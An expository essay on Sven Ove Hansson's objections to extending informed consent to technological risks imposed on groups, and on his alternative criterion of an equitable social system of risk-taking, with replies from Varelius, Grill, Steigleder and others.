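# Sven Ove Hansson on informed consent and social decisions about technological risk

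## The case for asking the public's consent to technological risks

Sven Ove Hansson is a Swedish philosopher, much of whose work concerns risk imposition, meaning any act that exposes someone else to a possible harm, such as opening a chemical plant next to a town. In 2006 he argued that informed consent, the rule that governs what doctors may do to patients, cannot settle whether anyone may impose a risk on a whole group of people. His reasons were that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the group, that every member would hold a veto, and that the rule gives people no part in drawing up the plan they accept or refuse. He was answering ethicists who had argued since the early 1980s that engineers, planners and companies owe the people they endanger roughly what doctors owe their patients.

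### Informed consent in medicine

A person gives informed consent when she has the information she needs to decide and voluntarily agrees to what another person proposes to do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry divides this into four parts: the doctor discloses the facts in full, the patient understands them, she answers voluntarily, and she is capable of making the decision. According to *The right and rite of informed consent*, a 1988 article in the *Law & Society Review*, American law requires physicians to describe the patient's condition, the available procedures with their benefits and risks, and the alternatives.

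A patient may also refuse, and then the doctor must stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a veto that one non-expert holds even against many experts. If a Jehovah's Witness understands that she may die without a blood transfusion and refuses it on religious grounds, her doctors must respect her decision, even if they are sure it is a bad one. The veto covers only substantial interventions in a person's body or private sphere, and it can be overridden if a refusal would put other people in severe danger. If a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors turn to a proxy or to instructions she left earlier.

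The requirement of consent is fairly recent. An ancient Hippocratic text, quoted in the same entry, advises the physician to "conceal most things from the patient". The Nuremberg Code, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, laid down the opposite rule for research: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." In *Entering the Social Experiment*, Fisher and Lightner (2009) trace this rule through the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration of 1964 to the US National Research Act of 1974. Congress passed that act largely because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the course of the disease. Fisher and Lightner borrow the phrase "disaster response" for this history, which fits because the rule repeatedly grew stricter after experiments on people who had not consented.

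Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), did much to give the practice a theory, which they base on autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own choices. As Fisher and Lightner report the argument, respect for autonomy creates a duty not to interfere with other people's choices and, "in special relationships", a duty to help them choose. In this account, the doctor's obligation to inform comes from the duty to help. So anyone who wants to extend informed consent to technology has to show that an engineer has that kind of relationship with the people who will live beside what she builds.

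Appealing to autonomy is not enough to show that technological risks require the public's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who demands the next available organ. Her demand may be perfectly autonomous, but it gives her no right to jump the queue. People have the final say over some matters and not others, and it takes a further argument to establish which. The clearest example of something they have the final say over is their own body. This gives defenders of consent to technological risk some support, because a pollutant or a dose of radiation enters the body just as a drug does, and the person who released it did not ask for consent.

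### Engineering as an experiment on people

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that an engineering project is an experiment, with its makers as the experimenters and the people who will live with it as the subjects. In a passage from a later edition that Fisher and Lightner quote, they write that "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". They add that engineering in this respect closely parallels the testing of new drugs, but on a much larger scale. If they are right, engineers need no new ethics of their own, because the people exposed to a project are research subjects and there is already broad agreement on what experimenters owe them.

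The argument works only if introducing a new technology is literally an experiment. Engineers test parts and prototypes, but a technology's full effects remain uncertain until large numbers of people use it or live near it. The Dutch philosopher van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a new technology is in fact an experiment, even if its makers don't call it one, because unexpected social consequences remain possible and even likely after every reasonable effort to foresee them. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) made a similar point in *Society as a laboratory*, observing that researchers increasingly test their work outside the laboratory. They argued that these researchers' responsibility should grow accordingly, and gave several cases in which it had not.

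Martin and Schinzinger concluded from the analogy that engineers should give the public the kind of advice a responsible physician gives when prescribing a drug with possible side effects. They held that engineers should also respect each person's right to decide whether to enter the experiment.

A drug trial, though, has a list of names, and a dam or a power station has no such list. Martin and Schinzinger saw the difficulty and set two conditions for cases in which the engineer cannot readily identify the individuals at risk. Van de Poel quotes both:

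- Someone has spread widely, and in understandable form, the information that a rational person would need.
- A group that collectively represents many people of like interests, concerns and exposure to risk has offered consent on the subjects' behalf.

Under the first condition, engineers publish information about a risk instead of discussing it with each resident, as a doctor would with a patient. They must supply what a rational person would want to know, but unlike doctors, they don't have to check that each resident has understood the information or even read it.

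The second condition introduces proxy consent, which medicine also uses. A medical proxy speaks for one named patient who cannot speak for herself, whereas Martin and Schinzinger's group speaks for many competent adults who could speak for themselves if they were reached. The group's members seem to qualify because they want similar things and face the same danger as the absent people, and so have reason to judge the risk as those people would. This makes them better qualified than a distant official. But van de Poel points out that the condition doesn't specify whether the group must be unanimous or may decide by majority. A requirement of unanimity would let one member stop the project. Under majority rule, the outvoted members and everyone who thinks as they do would bear a risk they refused, and it is doubtful whether the procedure should still be called "informed consent".

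The analogy with medicine is also imperfect because engineers are less prepared than doctors to inform people about side effects. Doctors know something about the side effects of treatment because they study the body. The side effects of a technology are often social, and engineers, as Fisher and Lightner remark, do not study society. Fisher and Lightner still think engineers should inform people, by describing several possible futures without claiming to predict one, and that their training should prepare them to do so. They also argue that graduate students in engineering laboratories have a claim to informed consent of their own, since they carry out much of the research, mostly without having thought about their part in a social experiment. Fisher and Lightner would have laboratory directors take care of this in regular group meetings.

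The idea has lasted and is still taught to students. In 2003 Daniel Sarewitz and Edward Woodhouse compared the spread of nanotechnology to a clinical trial that technologists were conducting on society, and noted the broad agreement that nobody should take part in a scientific experiment without prior informed consent. A European expert group on science and governance wrote in 2007 that citizens were being enrolled without negotiation "in experiments which are not called by name". *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a chapter in an online university textbook, argues that since society insists on strict ethical controls for experimental medical therapies, and new technologies can affect people at least as much, consistency requires equally strict controls on new technologies.

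That argument is hard to resist, but it proves less than Martin and Schinzinger wanted. Research ethics has several controls besides consent, including independent review of the experiment and a favourable balance of risks and benefits. Someone could fully accept the demand for consistency and call for strict review of new technologies without asking for the public's consent. To justify requiring consent, a defender has to explain what would still be wrong with a risk that competent reviewers had approved.

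### Land use, nuclear waste and business

Other writers applied the idea beyond engineering. Simmons extended it to town and country planning in "Consent and Fairness in Planning Land Use" (1987). Planning resembles Martin and Schinzinger's case in that a decision about where to put a road or a factory changes the lives of people who own none of the land and have signed no agreement. In 1998, Rowan proposed informed consent as an ethical principle for business. The idea is easier to apply there, at least in part, because a company deals with its employees and customers individually, much as a doctor deals with patients, and can tell each of them what the job or the product involves, although it deals with the neighbours of its plant only as a group.

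Nuclear waste became a main test case for consent. The danger is concentrated in one place, while the electricity went to many. Van de Poel notes that the waste has to be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, so most of the people at risk do not exist yet. In her book *Burying Uncertainty*, the American philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1993) argued against geological disposal, the plan to bury the waste deep in rock. She also wrote a separate article on consent, *Consent and nuclear waste disposal* (1993).

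The campaign group Probe International made the same demand in *Protecting Communities and Individuals When Siting a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility* (1996), a submission to the Canadian review panel. It objected that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited's proposed process for choosing a disposal site shut many affected parties out of the decision, and it asked for informed consent from "all potentially affected communities". It gave a moral reason, that consent would help protect people from the facility's costs and risks, and a practical one, that a fairer process was more likely to produce a site.

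Under that proposal, the community gives consent. For individuals, the submission recommends preserving their property rights at common law, which allow an owner to sue over damage to her land. In medicine one person hears the facts, gives the consent and holds the veto, whereas here a resident who disagrees with her neighbours has to go to court. Probe International may well have been right that this was the best protection available, but it gives the resident less control than a patient has.

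By 2013 the US government was using the language of consent. In *Public Preferences Related to Consent-Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities*, a study for the Department of Energy, Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2013) examined what the public wanted from such a programme.

Critics had appeared early. T. A. Long examined informed consent in engineering in an essay review in 1983, the year the textbook came out, and Martin and Schinzinger answered with a commentary in the same volume of the *Business and Professional Ethics Journal*. Simmons also drew a commentary, Fotion's *Simmons and the Concept of Consent* (1987), on the concept on which the whole proposal depends. One worry is that consent counts only if it comes from someone with the right to give it. There is rarely any doubt about who that is in a hospital, but with a bridge or a waste store, somebody first has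 to decide whose agreement is needed, and cannot settle that by asking for consent.

### Who judges whether a risk is worth taking

The best argument for seeking consent even to a risk that competent reviewers have passed is that estimating a risk differs from evaluating it. Asveld (2006) draws this distinction, which experts tend to overlook, in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*. Engineers are better placed than the neighbours to say how likely a tank is to leak, since that is largely a technical question. But whether the plant is worth that risk is a moral question, on which an engineering degree gives them no authority. If experts alone answer it, their own moral outlook decides the matter, and people with other outlooks have to live with the result. Asveld adds that even the estimates rest partly on moral, social and economic assumptions, because the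 evidence is often incomplete.

Asveld's example is the dispute over antennas for third-generation mobile phones. Opponents objected that the existing network was sufficient and that the new antennas served only luxury. Measuring radiation could not have answered this objection, because it concerned the technology's purpose. Patients and doctors seldom disagree about the purpose of treatment, since both want the patient to get well. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to treatment, one that covers the project's aims, though she would give each individual less power over the outcome than a patient has.

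Martin and Schinzinger draw an analogy between medicine and public life, which now favours the citizen because patients have acquired the right to refuse treatment. Plato, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, used the same analogy to argue that citizens should go to the man who knows how to govern, just as the sick go to a physician and do as they are told. Today, a Jehovah's Witness can refuse treatment even if her doctors are right about every medical fact. By the same reasoning, a resident's objection to a plant would count even if the engineers had correctly calculated that the danger was small.

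Conventional risk analysis does not account for such an objection. The analyst multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results for everyone affected. A woman who lives by the plant's fence affects the total only through her slightly higher chance of an early death, so the total is the same whether she welcomes the plant or dreads it. Martin and Schinzinger hold that someone must explain the plant to her, or to people in her situation, and wait for an answer, which may be no.

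## Hansson's objections to informed consent for groups

Suppose the woman by the fence says no. If she were a patient, her doctor would stop, and nobody else would be worse off. But her neighbours may want the plant for the jobs, and the company cannot build it for them without also building it beside her. In 2006 Hansson argued that informed consent cannot handle such cases. He made three separate objections to collective informed consent, meaning any procedure for obtaining informed consent from a group rather than from one person at a time. A defender has to answer all three.

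### Who has to be asked

Hansson's first objection is that nobody can identify the people affected by an engineering project precisely enough to ask for their consent. A surgeon knows whose consent she needs because she is going to operate on one person. But the effects of a chemical plant fade gradually with distance and time, so there is no clear boundary between people who are affected and people who aren't. Residents of the next street should clearly be asked. It is much less clear whether to ask people who drive behind the company's tankers, or a town downstream that would be in danger only if the river flooded in the same week as a leak.

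Wong discusses a case in which the list would have to include everyone in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, would affect people all over the world and many who are not yet born, whom nobody can ask. Wong adds that people cannot opt out of some forms of it, so it is unclear how their agreement could be voluntary.

Kalle Grill, who examines public health measures such as adding fluoride to drinking water, gives two reasons against the obvious repair of asking only the people whom a project seriously affects (*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, 2009). First, for a liberal, any restriction on a person's options needs a justification, so she should not be left out just because the effect on her is small. Second, policy makers can seldom sort people by how much a measure affects them, except very roughly, by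 where they live or work.

The vague boundary of the affected group is a stronger objection to informed consent than to voting. Town boundaries are often arbitrary, but elections held within them still count because the winning mayor claims only that enough voters chose her. A company that claims informed consent is claiming that each affected person consented, which is false for anyone missing from its list. A defender could still answer that asking most of the affected people is better than asking none, and the first objection alone does not rule that out.

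### One refusal in a thousand

Even if the company had a perfect list of the people affected, giving each of them the individual veto that a patient has would let any one of them stop the project. Hansson thinks it unrealistic to give that power to everyone whom an engineering project affects. Van de Poel adds that it may also be undesirable, because one person could block a project no matter how much it would benefit society.

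An invented example shows how unanimity becomes very unlikely as a group grows. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a proposed plant, and that each of them, independently of the others, would agree to it with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. With only 100 neighbours, the chance would be about 37 per cent. To have an even chance with 1,000, the company would need a project that each neighbour had only about one chance in 1,440 of refusing.

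Real neighbours talk to one another, so their answers are not independent, and a popular project would probably do better than this. A single determined opponent could still stop it. A resident who didn't mind the plant might also refuse in the hope that the company would pay her to sign.

Suppose that 1,000 patients each accept a drug with the same probability. About 990 take it and about ten do not. Those ten refusals do not affect the other patients, whereas ten refusals among the neighbours would block the plant for everyone. Van de Poel attributes this difference to the kind of risk involved. Patients usually bear the risks of treatment individually, and so do the users of some technologies, such as sunscreen containing nanoparticles, which anyone who dislikes the risk can choose not to use. A nuclear meltdown or an explosion at a chemical plant, however, endangers everyone nearby together.

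Hansson makes the point more generally in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007), where he considers the rule of actual consensus. Under this rule, people may impose a risk only if everyone concerned actually agrees to it. Anyone who drives a car in a town slightly raises the risk of death for others there, so any resident could forbid any other resident to drive in the town. They would all block one another, resulting in "a society of stalemates".

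*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) goes further, with a case in which two people cannot both have a veto. Someone must either go out driving, which very slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of dying, or stay in her upstairs apartment, which very slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse and kill the neighbour below. Engineers could face the same problem with an ageing dam if draining the reservoir would leave one village without water and keeping it full might drown another. This is worse for the consent model than a stalemate, which at least leaves things as they are, because here somebody may veto leaving things as they are.

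One response is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, rather than what they agree to now. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi supposed that they would know how likely they were to end up in each position, and would choose the society with the highest expected utility, the average value of its positions weighted by their probabilities. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds neither version much use for judging real risks, because not knowing one's place in society is unlike the uncertainties people face. A defender of informed consent has another reason to reject this approach, which is that the imagined people are never actually informed or asked, and the real neighbours get no chance to refuse.

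### Accepting a finished plan

Hansson's third objection, which he calls the most important, is that informed consent only lets the public accept or refuse a proposal. By the time anyone is asked for consent, somebody has already decided which problem to solve and which solutions to consider. The objection would apply even if the company had listed everyone and they had all signed. Hansson thinks the public should take part in the whole decision, including developing the alternatives.

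Hansson cites the French mathematician and politician Condorcet, who divided a whole decision into three stages in a plan for a constitution that he presented to the National Convention in February 1793. In the first stage, people discuss the principles that should guide the decision, the different sides of the question and the consequences of deciding it one way or another. They speak for themselves, and nobody tries to form a majority. A second discussion clarifies the question and combines opinions into a small, manageable set of alternatives. People choose between these alternatives only in the third stage.

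The residents of a town that produces too much rubbish might first discuss how much they would pay to produce less of it, and whether it is fair to send it elsewhere. They might then narrow the options to an incinerator by the river, a bigger recycling scheme and a contract with the next town. A company that arrives with finished drawings for the incinerator and asks for consent has gone through these two stages without them. The residents can refuse, and they can say they would have preferred the recycling scheme, but nobody has to act on that preference. Opponents of the new mobile phone antennas had a similar complaint. They doubted that anyone needed the network, and asking them to consent to a particular mast would not have reopened that question.

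This is less of a problem in medicine. Patient and doctor usually agree on the aim already, so they have little to settle at the first stage. The doctor may tell the patient about the alternatives rather than work them out with her, but if the possible treatments are well established, there may not be much left to work out.

A defender of consent can reply that a veto also gives people influence over the earlier stages. If any resident can stop the incinerator, the company has a strong reason to find out what residents want before designing it. This is a good reply, but it relies on the individual veto, a part of informed consent that Hansson's second objection makes hard to keep. Without the veto, the company has less reason to consult residents early.

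The third objection also doesn't fully support Hansson's conclusion that informed consent does not apply to groups. Wong notes that people can consent to a project without having taken part in developing it. People can also take part without consenting. For example, a resident may speak at every meeting, lose the final vote and live beside an incinerator she never agreed to. The third objection therefore shows that consent is not enough. Hansson needs the veto objection to show that consent isn't required either, so that objection matters more to his case than his own ranking suggests.

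### Customers and employees

Hansson accepts that informed consent may apply where a company deals with people individually, as it does with customers and employees. His objections therefore don't rule out all of Rowan's proposal to make it a principle of business ethics. A shop knows who is buying a ladder, and one customer's decision not to buy doesn't stop others from buying. The customer had no part in designing the ladder, but this matters less than it does with the incinerator because she can usually buy another ladder or do without.

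Employees are a harder case. A welder may be able to refuse a dangerous shift without stopping anyone else from working it. But if an employer wants to introduce a solvent that all 200 people in a hall will breathe, one refusal would again decide the matter for everybody, even though every one of them is on the company's payroll. Whether each person can refuse the risk for herself alone seems to matter more than whether the company has a relationship with her.

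### Can a group consent without vetoes?

Martin and Schinzinger's proposal of proxy consent addresses the first two objections by replacing the group with a few representatives, who are easy to identify and much more likely to all agree. This higher chance of agreement depends on proxies accepting the plant for people who would refuse it. If twelve proxies each accept with probability 0.99, all of them accept 89 per cent of the time, but about ten of the 1,000 neighbours in the earlier example would still refuse. If each proxy refused whenever anyone she represented would refuse, the chance of agreement would fall back to one in 23,000.

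This problem underlies the dilemma van de Poel sees in proxy consent, where requiring unanimity keeps the veto but majority rule may no longer count as informed consent. He suggests that majority rule might still respect people's autonomy in another way, with its own justification. That may well be so, but the comparison with medicine was attractive because a surgeon can say that this patient agreed to this operation, and the engineer could no longer say the equivalent. Grill points out that a vote among patients could not replace the individual patient's consent to treatment.

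The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to the veto objection in 2009. He argued that a veto is sometimes right even in collective decisions, and that where it is not, each person's power over the decision should depend on what she has at stake. By this standard, someone whose health the plant threatens should have more say than someone who would lose a pleasant view.

To compare such interests, Varelius adapted a scale that Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg published in 1991 for judging how serious crimes are. They graded a harm by its typical effect on the victim's standard of living, with levels rising from bare subsistence through minimal and adequate well-being to a more comfortable life. Varelius gave numerical values to moves up and down his version to illustrate the calculations that collective informed consent would involve. He warned that the real differences are not always so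 large or clear.

Because power depends on interests, ownership does not guarantee a veto. Varelius thinks it would be counter-intuitive to let a landowner veto the use of land that means nothing to her if other people could survive only by using it. He also rejects the argument that people own themselves and may therefore veto anything that uses them or trespasses on them. If that were right, he says, a person could have a moral duty to do something only if she wanted to. His objection weakens the case for a veto over every pollutant that enters the body, though a person's interest in her health could still give her a large say.

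Varelius would also compensate people whose interests an arrangement infringes. He considers the objections that this might cost too much and that people might take the money and then use the arrangement like everyone else. He leaves open how likely that is, but replies that efficiency should not come before moral acceptability, and that any decision method that pays compensation is open to the same abuse.

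A weighted say offers a way to settle the conflict between the two villages over the dam, because one can compare what each stands to lose. It also handles a difficulty Grill finds in simpler rules. If a group consents whenever a large enough fraction of its members do, people who never choose an unhealthy option can vote, out of concern for others, to take it away from those who often choose it. One might therefore count only people who consent for their own sake. Grill imagines a community of 24 that is considering a ban on gambling. Twenty addicts want the ban for themselves, two people who hardly ever gamble support it for the addicts' sake, and two keen gamblers refuse. If 70 per cent must consent out of self-interest, the ban passes with 83 per cent. Then five more people who hardly ever gamble move in, all in favour of the ban. The figure drops to 69 per cent and the ban fails, although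 no one new opposes it. Under Varelius's rule, the newcomers' arrival would hardly matter, because they have very little at stake and would therefore have very little weight.

Even so, a weighted say faces much the same dilemma as proxy consent. Suppose that ten neighbours of the plant face a serious danger to their health and have 50 votes each, while 990 other people would get slightly cheaper electricity and have one vote each. If everyone votes for their own interest, the plant is approved by 990 votes to 500, even though everyone in serious danger voted against it. With 100 votes each, the ten would win by 1,000 to 990, but eleven more customers would reverse the result. Their refusal would be final only if no number of customers could outvote them, and then each of them would in effect have a veto.

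Varelius could reply that people should have a veto when a project might kill them. But most large projects carry some chance of killing someone, so the stalemates would return unless he also considered how small that chance was. Then a neighbour with a one-in-a-million chance of dying might have no more say than someone worried about the view.

Someone also has to judge how much each person has at stake, whereas a hospital lets a Jehovah's Witness refuse blood without first assessing her reasons. If officials went by typical effects on living standards, as von Hirsch and Jareborg do for crimes, a woman who dreads the plant would have the same say as an equally close neighbour who doesn't care about it. The officials would also have to decide which effects count. Varelius considers defining morally relevant effects in terms of health, well-being or needs, but finds a problem with doing so,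 and part of Hansson's first objection therefore remains unanswered.

Compensation does not turn a refusal into consent either. If the company offers a resident money to accept the plant and she agrees, she has consented. If she refuses, and the company builds the plant anyway and sends her a cheque, she is like a homeowner whose house the state has bought by compulsory purchase, perhaps at a fair price but without her agreement.

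Varelius shows that a defender of collective decisions need not give everyone a veto. But where people have only a weighted say, his proposal looks more like a theory of fair decisions than a form of consent. Wong reports that it remains controversial whether group consent is genuine consent and what would justify it. Grill avoids part of this difficulty by treating group consent as a metaphor, so the question becomes when one may treat a group as if it had consented. Grill allows that such consent may carry substantial moral weight without completely justifying what happens to the members who refused.

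None of this answers the third objection. Varelius's reply concerns how much power people have over a decision, but a resident with 50 votes on the incinerator still can't vote for the recycling scheme. Proxies could do better, because a dozen people can work with engineers for months more easily than 1,000 can. Martin and Schinzinger ask proxies only to offer consent on other people's behalf, but a company could bring them in before it had a plan, so that they took part in Condorcet's first two stages. However, the longer they worked with the engineers, the less they might think like the neighbours they represented.

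## Hansson's alternative: when a risk may be imposed on someone

Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system from which she herself benefits. This right is meant to protect the neighbours of a chemical plant from bearing its dangers for other people's benefit, without giving them a veto. Hansson also rejects the method risk analysts already use to decide whether a plant is worth its risks, which requires nobody's consent, because it would let a company endanger a few people whenever enough others gained.

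### Adding up risks across people

Risk analysts multiply each harm by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths counts the same as one certain death. They add up these weighted harms for everyone affected and compare the total with the total benefits.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that comparing expected deaths can work well for events that happen often. If a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, then about 100 more people will die each year without them, because chance variations largely cancel out over so many accidents. They don't cancel out in a single decision. Suppose someone must choose between a 0.001 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of one that kills one person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know which choice will lead to fewer deaths.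 Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the expected number when such a decision is considered on its own.

His other objection is about fairness. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman is competent to stop it. If he goes in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. On the standard calculation, the repairman must go in. Hansson replies that a rational person might decide against sending him, to avoid treating one man unfairly and infringing his rights. The calculation also gives the same result whether the man volunteers or his manager orders him in.

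Hansson objects that such sums let a large enough advantage to one person justify any disadvantage to another. They depend on interpersonal compensability, the assumption that a benefit to one person can cancel out a harm to another. This is a stronger assumption than interpersonal comparability, which requires only that we can tell which of the two is larger. For example, a surgeon may be sure that a kidney would help a dying patient far more than losing it would harm a healthy stranger, and still deny that the patient's gain makes up for the stranger's loss.

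Hansson contrasts two ways of weighing risks against benefits. In collectivist risk-weighing, an option is acceptable if the sum of everyone's benefits outweighs the sum of everyone's risks. In individualist risk-weighing, it is acceptable only if each person's benefits outweigh that person's risk.

Collectivist and individualist risk-weighing can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a plant makes safety valves for gas heaters. It adds a yearly death risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of its 100 neighbours, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. Its valves remove a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million for each of a million users elsewhere, which prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year. Each neighbour therefore takes on 1,000 times as much risk as each user avoids. The plant is acceptable under collectivist risk-weighing because it prevents ten times as many deaths as it causes, but it is unacceptable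 under individualist risk-weighing if the neighbours gain nothing from it, however many users there are.

Hansson finds both extremes implausible. His example against collectivist risk-weighing is a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total damage to health. The people living next to it bear the entire health risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits, but only the totals count in collectivist risk-weighing. Individualist risk-weighing would forbid almost all technology. For example, strangers who drive around Stockholm endanger Hansson through accidents and air pollution without benefiting him, and he doesn't benefit them by driving either. The result is close to the stalemate that individual vetoes would cause, except that technology would be blocked even if nobody objected.

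Expected deaths can still be useful for narrower questions. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, point out that the measure may be valuable when the options don't differ in factors such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. If the valve company had to choose between two filters that protect the same neighbours at the same price, it could reasonably pick the one with fewer expected deaths.

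### A right that can be overridden

Robert Nozick raised the problem for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a woman has a right not to be killed by you. Nozick asked how high the probability of killing her must be to violate that right. If any probability is enough, her right would again forbid driving.

Hansson thinks that a theory of rights would have to take from somewhere else any threshold, such as one in a million, below which the right no longer applies. People who believe in rights traditionally hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Nozick observed that since they set no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur, they can't credibly set a minimum probability for larger ones. Hansson holds his view while conceding that a small chance of a great harm is not the same as a small harm, and that a theory may treat the two differently. A threshold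 would also let risks add up. With a limit of 1 in 50,000 per plant, the valve plant would pass, and so would each of ten more like it on the same street.

Hansson starts instead from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed, through the actions of others, to a risk of negative impact such as damage to her health or property. A prima facie right holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Hansson calls the question of when overriding this right is justified the "exemption problem".

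If the neighbours have a prima facie right, the company must show why it is acceptable to expose a particular woman, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, to the plant's risk, whereas standard risk analysis requires it to show that the risk is acceptable in itself. He sees a similar difference in the debate over nuclear energy, where supporters stress how small the risks are and opponents question the act of risking a calamity at all. He also notes that the right can be overridden without being cancelled, so a company that is allowed to build its plant could still owe the neighbours something, such as continued efforts to make the plant safer.

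### From drivers to a social system

To solve the exemption problem, Hansson loosens individualist risk-weighing step by step. He begins with drivers, who endanger one another but may each drive in return. He supposes that all are better off as a result, so an arrangement in which several people accept the same risk for their mutual benefit seems permissible.

That covers too little, since it lets people exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Suppose you live near a factory that makes product A, which you don't use, and you use product B, which is made far away. Someone who lives near the factory that makes B uses A but not B. Each of you benefits only from the factory that endangers the other. Hansson therefore extends the exception to any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

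Requiring only that a social system of risk-taking work to the exposed person's advantage allows too much. Hansson imagines a society with two classes of workers, one that leads a protected life and one that does all the dangerous jobs. The workers with dangerous jobs are only marginally better off than they would be outside society. The system works to their advantage, but the other class gets nearly all of the gain. He concludes that people exposed to risk can also demand a fair share of the advantages. His full criterion is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

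In 2004 Hansson called this a preliminary proposal. He returned to the topic in *Social decisions about risk and risk-taking* (*Social Choice and Welfare*, 2007). In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2022, he says more cautiously that the criterion may be part of the solution. He adds that such a system can be required to eliminate or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

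The neighbours gain nothing from the valve plant itself, so its risk to them is acceptable only if they gain enough from risks that other people bear. Suppose there are many such plants, each with its own neighbours, and each plant's product removes a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million for everyone who uses it. Someone living beside one plant would have to use the products of 1,000 others to break even. If she used 1,500, her yearly risk of death would be 1 in 200,000 lower than without the system. But someone who used the same products and didn't live near a plant would gain three times as much. The company could make the system fairer by fitting a better filter or paying the neighbours, and the government could put the next plant in another town. Benefits other than safety, such as jobs, would count too.

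If the system is judged as a whole, a careless plant might pass because its neighbours are still better off with the system, including that plant, than with no system at all. If the alternative is life outside society, as in the example of the two classes, almost any working economy leaves almost everyone better off. Most of the protection then has to come from the demand for equity.

### Looking back from possible futures

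In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), Hansson describes a way of thinking through particular decisions. The person deciding imagines that one of the possible futures has happened and looks back at her choice from there. She judges it by her present values and by the information she had when she made it. She then repeats this for each of her other options and from other possible futures, which she should search for systematically. She should choose an option that she judges morally acceptable from all of these viewpoints.

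Hansson's 2004 paper gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent risk that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds. If only the actual outcome mattered, she would have done the right thing, which Hansson considers contrary to common moral intuitions. Hypothetical retrospection would also require her to imagine looking back after a collapse, when she could hardly defend having taken such a chance.

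A disaster in one possible future does not automatically rule an option out, because almost anything people do could end in a death. In a future where a neighbour has died, the valve company might be able to say that her risk was low, that it had fitted the best filter available and that she was benefiting from a fair system. If it had decided not to build, it would also have to defend that decision in a future where a faulty heater has killed someone.

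Hansson gives a rule for dilemmas in which every option looks wrong from at least one viewpoint. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with 0 meaning that it violates none. The rule is to choose the option whose highest value of f across all viewpoints is lowest. An option that scores 0 from one viewpoint and 3 from another therefore loses to one that scores 2 from both. The rule resembles maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, but unlike maximin it takes probabilities into account. This is because f measures how wrong the choice was, which depends partly on how probable the outcomes seemed at the time.

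The scores come from the moral values of whoever is deciding. A company director and a neighbour could therefore consider the same futures and reach different conclusions. The procedure may stop the director from overlooking the future in which the neighbour dies, but it doesn't give the neighbour any part in the decision.

### Published criticisms

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that reciprocity can justify even ordinary driving. The fact that drivers all impose the same risk may explain why they may endanger one another, but not why they may endanger pedestrians and cyclists who don't drive. A wider exchange could include the cyclist, who may still need deliveries and ambulances. Steigleder thinks such an exchange requires the different risks people impose on one another to add up to the same potential harm, and objects that this is difficult to assess. Hansson's criterion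 requires only that the cyclist benefits and the terms are fair, not that the risks are equal. But that makes the assessment harder, because someone has to estimate the benefits as well.

Steigleder would also permit driving, but on the grounds that a careful driver can control the danger. He argues that people have a limited right to do things that endanger others, because forbidding all such actions would restrict their freedom too much. The right covers risks of minor harm, risks of damage that can be almost fully compensated, and risks of grave harm to single individuals if the person acting can be sufficiently sure of preventing it. Any other risk needs a special justification, such as the informed and voluntary agreement of the people exposed.

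This has the advantage that nobody has to compare everyone's risks and benefits before a driver may start her car. But Steigleder discusses only the danger of hitting a pedestrian, whereas Hansson's traffic example also includes disease from air pollution. A petrol car gives off fumes however carefully someone drives it. Careful operation doesn't eliminate a plant's routine emissions either, so the valve company would again need its neighbours' consent or some other special justification.

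*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* criticizes rights against risk more generally. One way to stop such a right from ruling out ordinary life is to treat it as non-absolute, so that anyone who infringes it owes compensation. The paper argues that this has significant practical problems, and that the right seems doomed without an adequate account of the threshold at which a risk begins to matter morally. Hansson's proposal avoids some of the difficulty because it justifies exposure to risk by a whole system. A town can have one set of traffic rules without working out what every driver owes every pedestrian for each journey.

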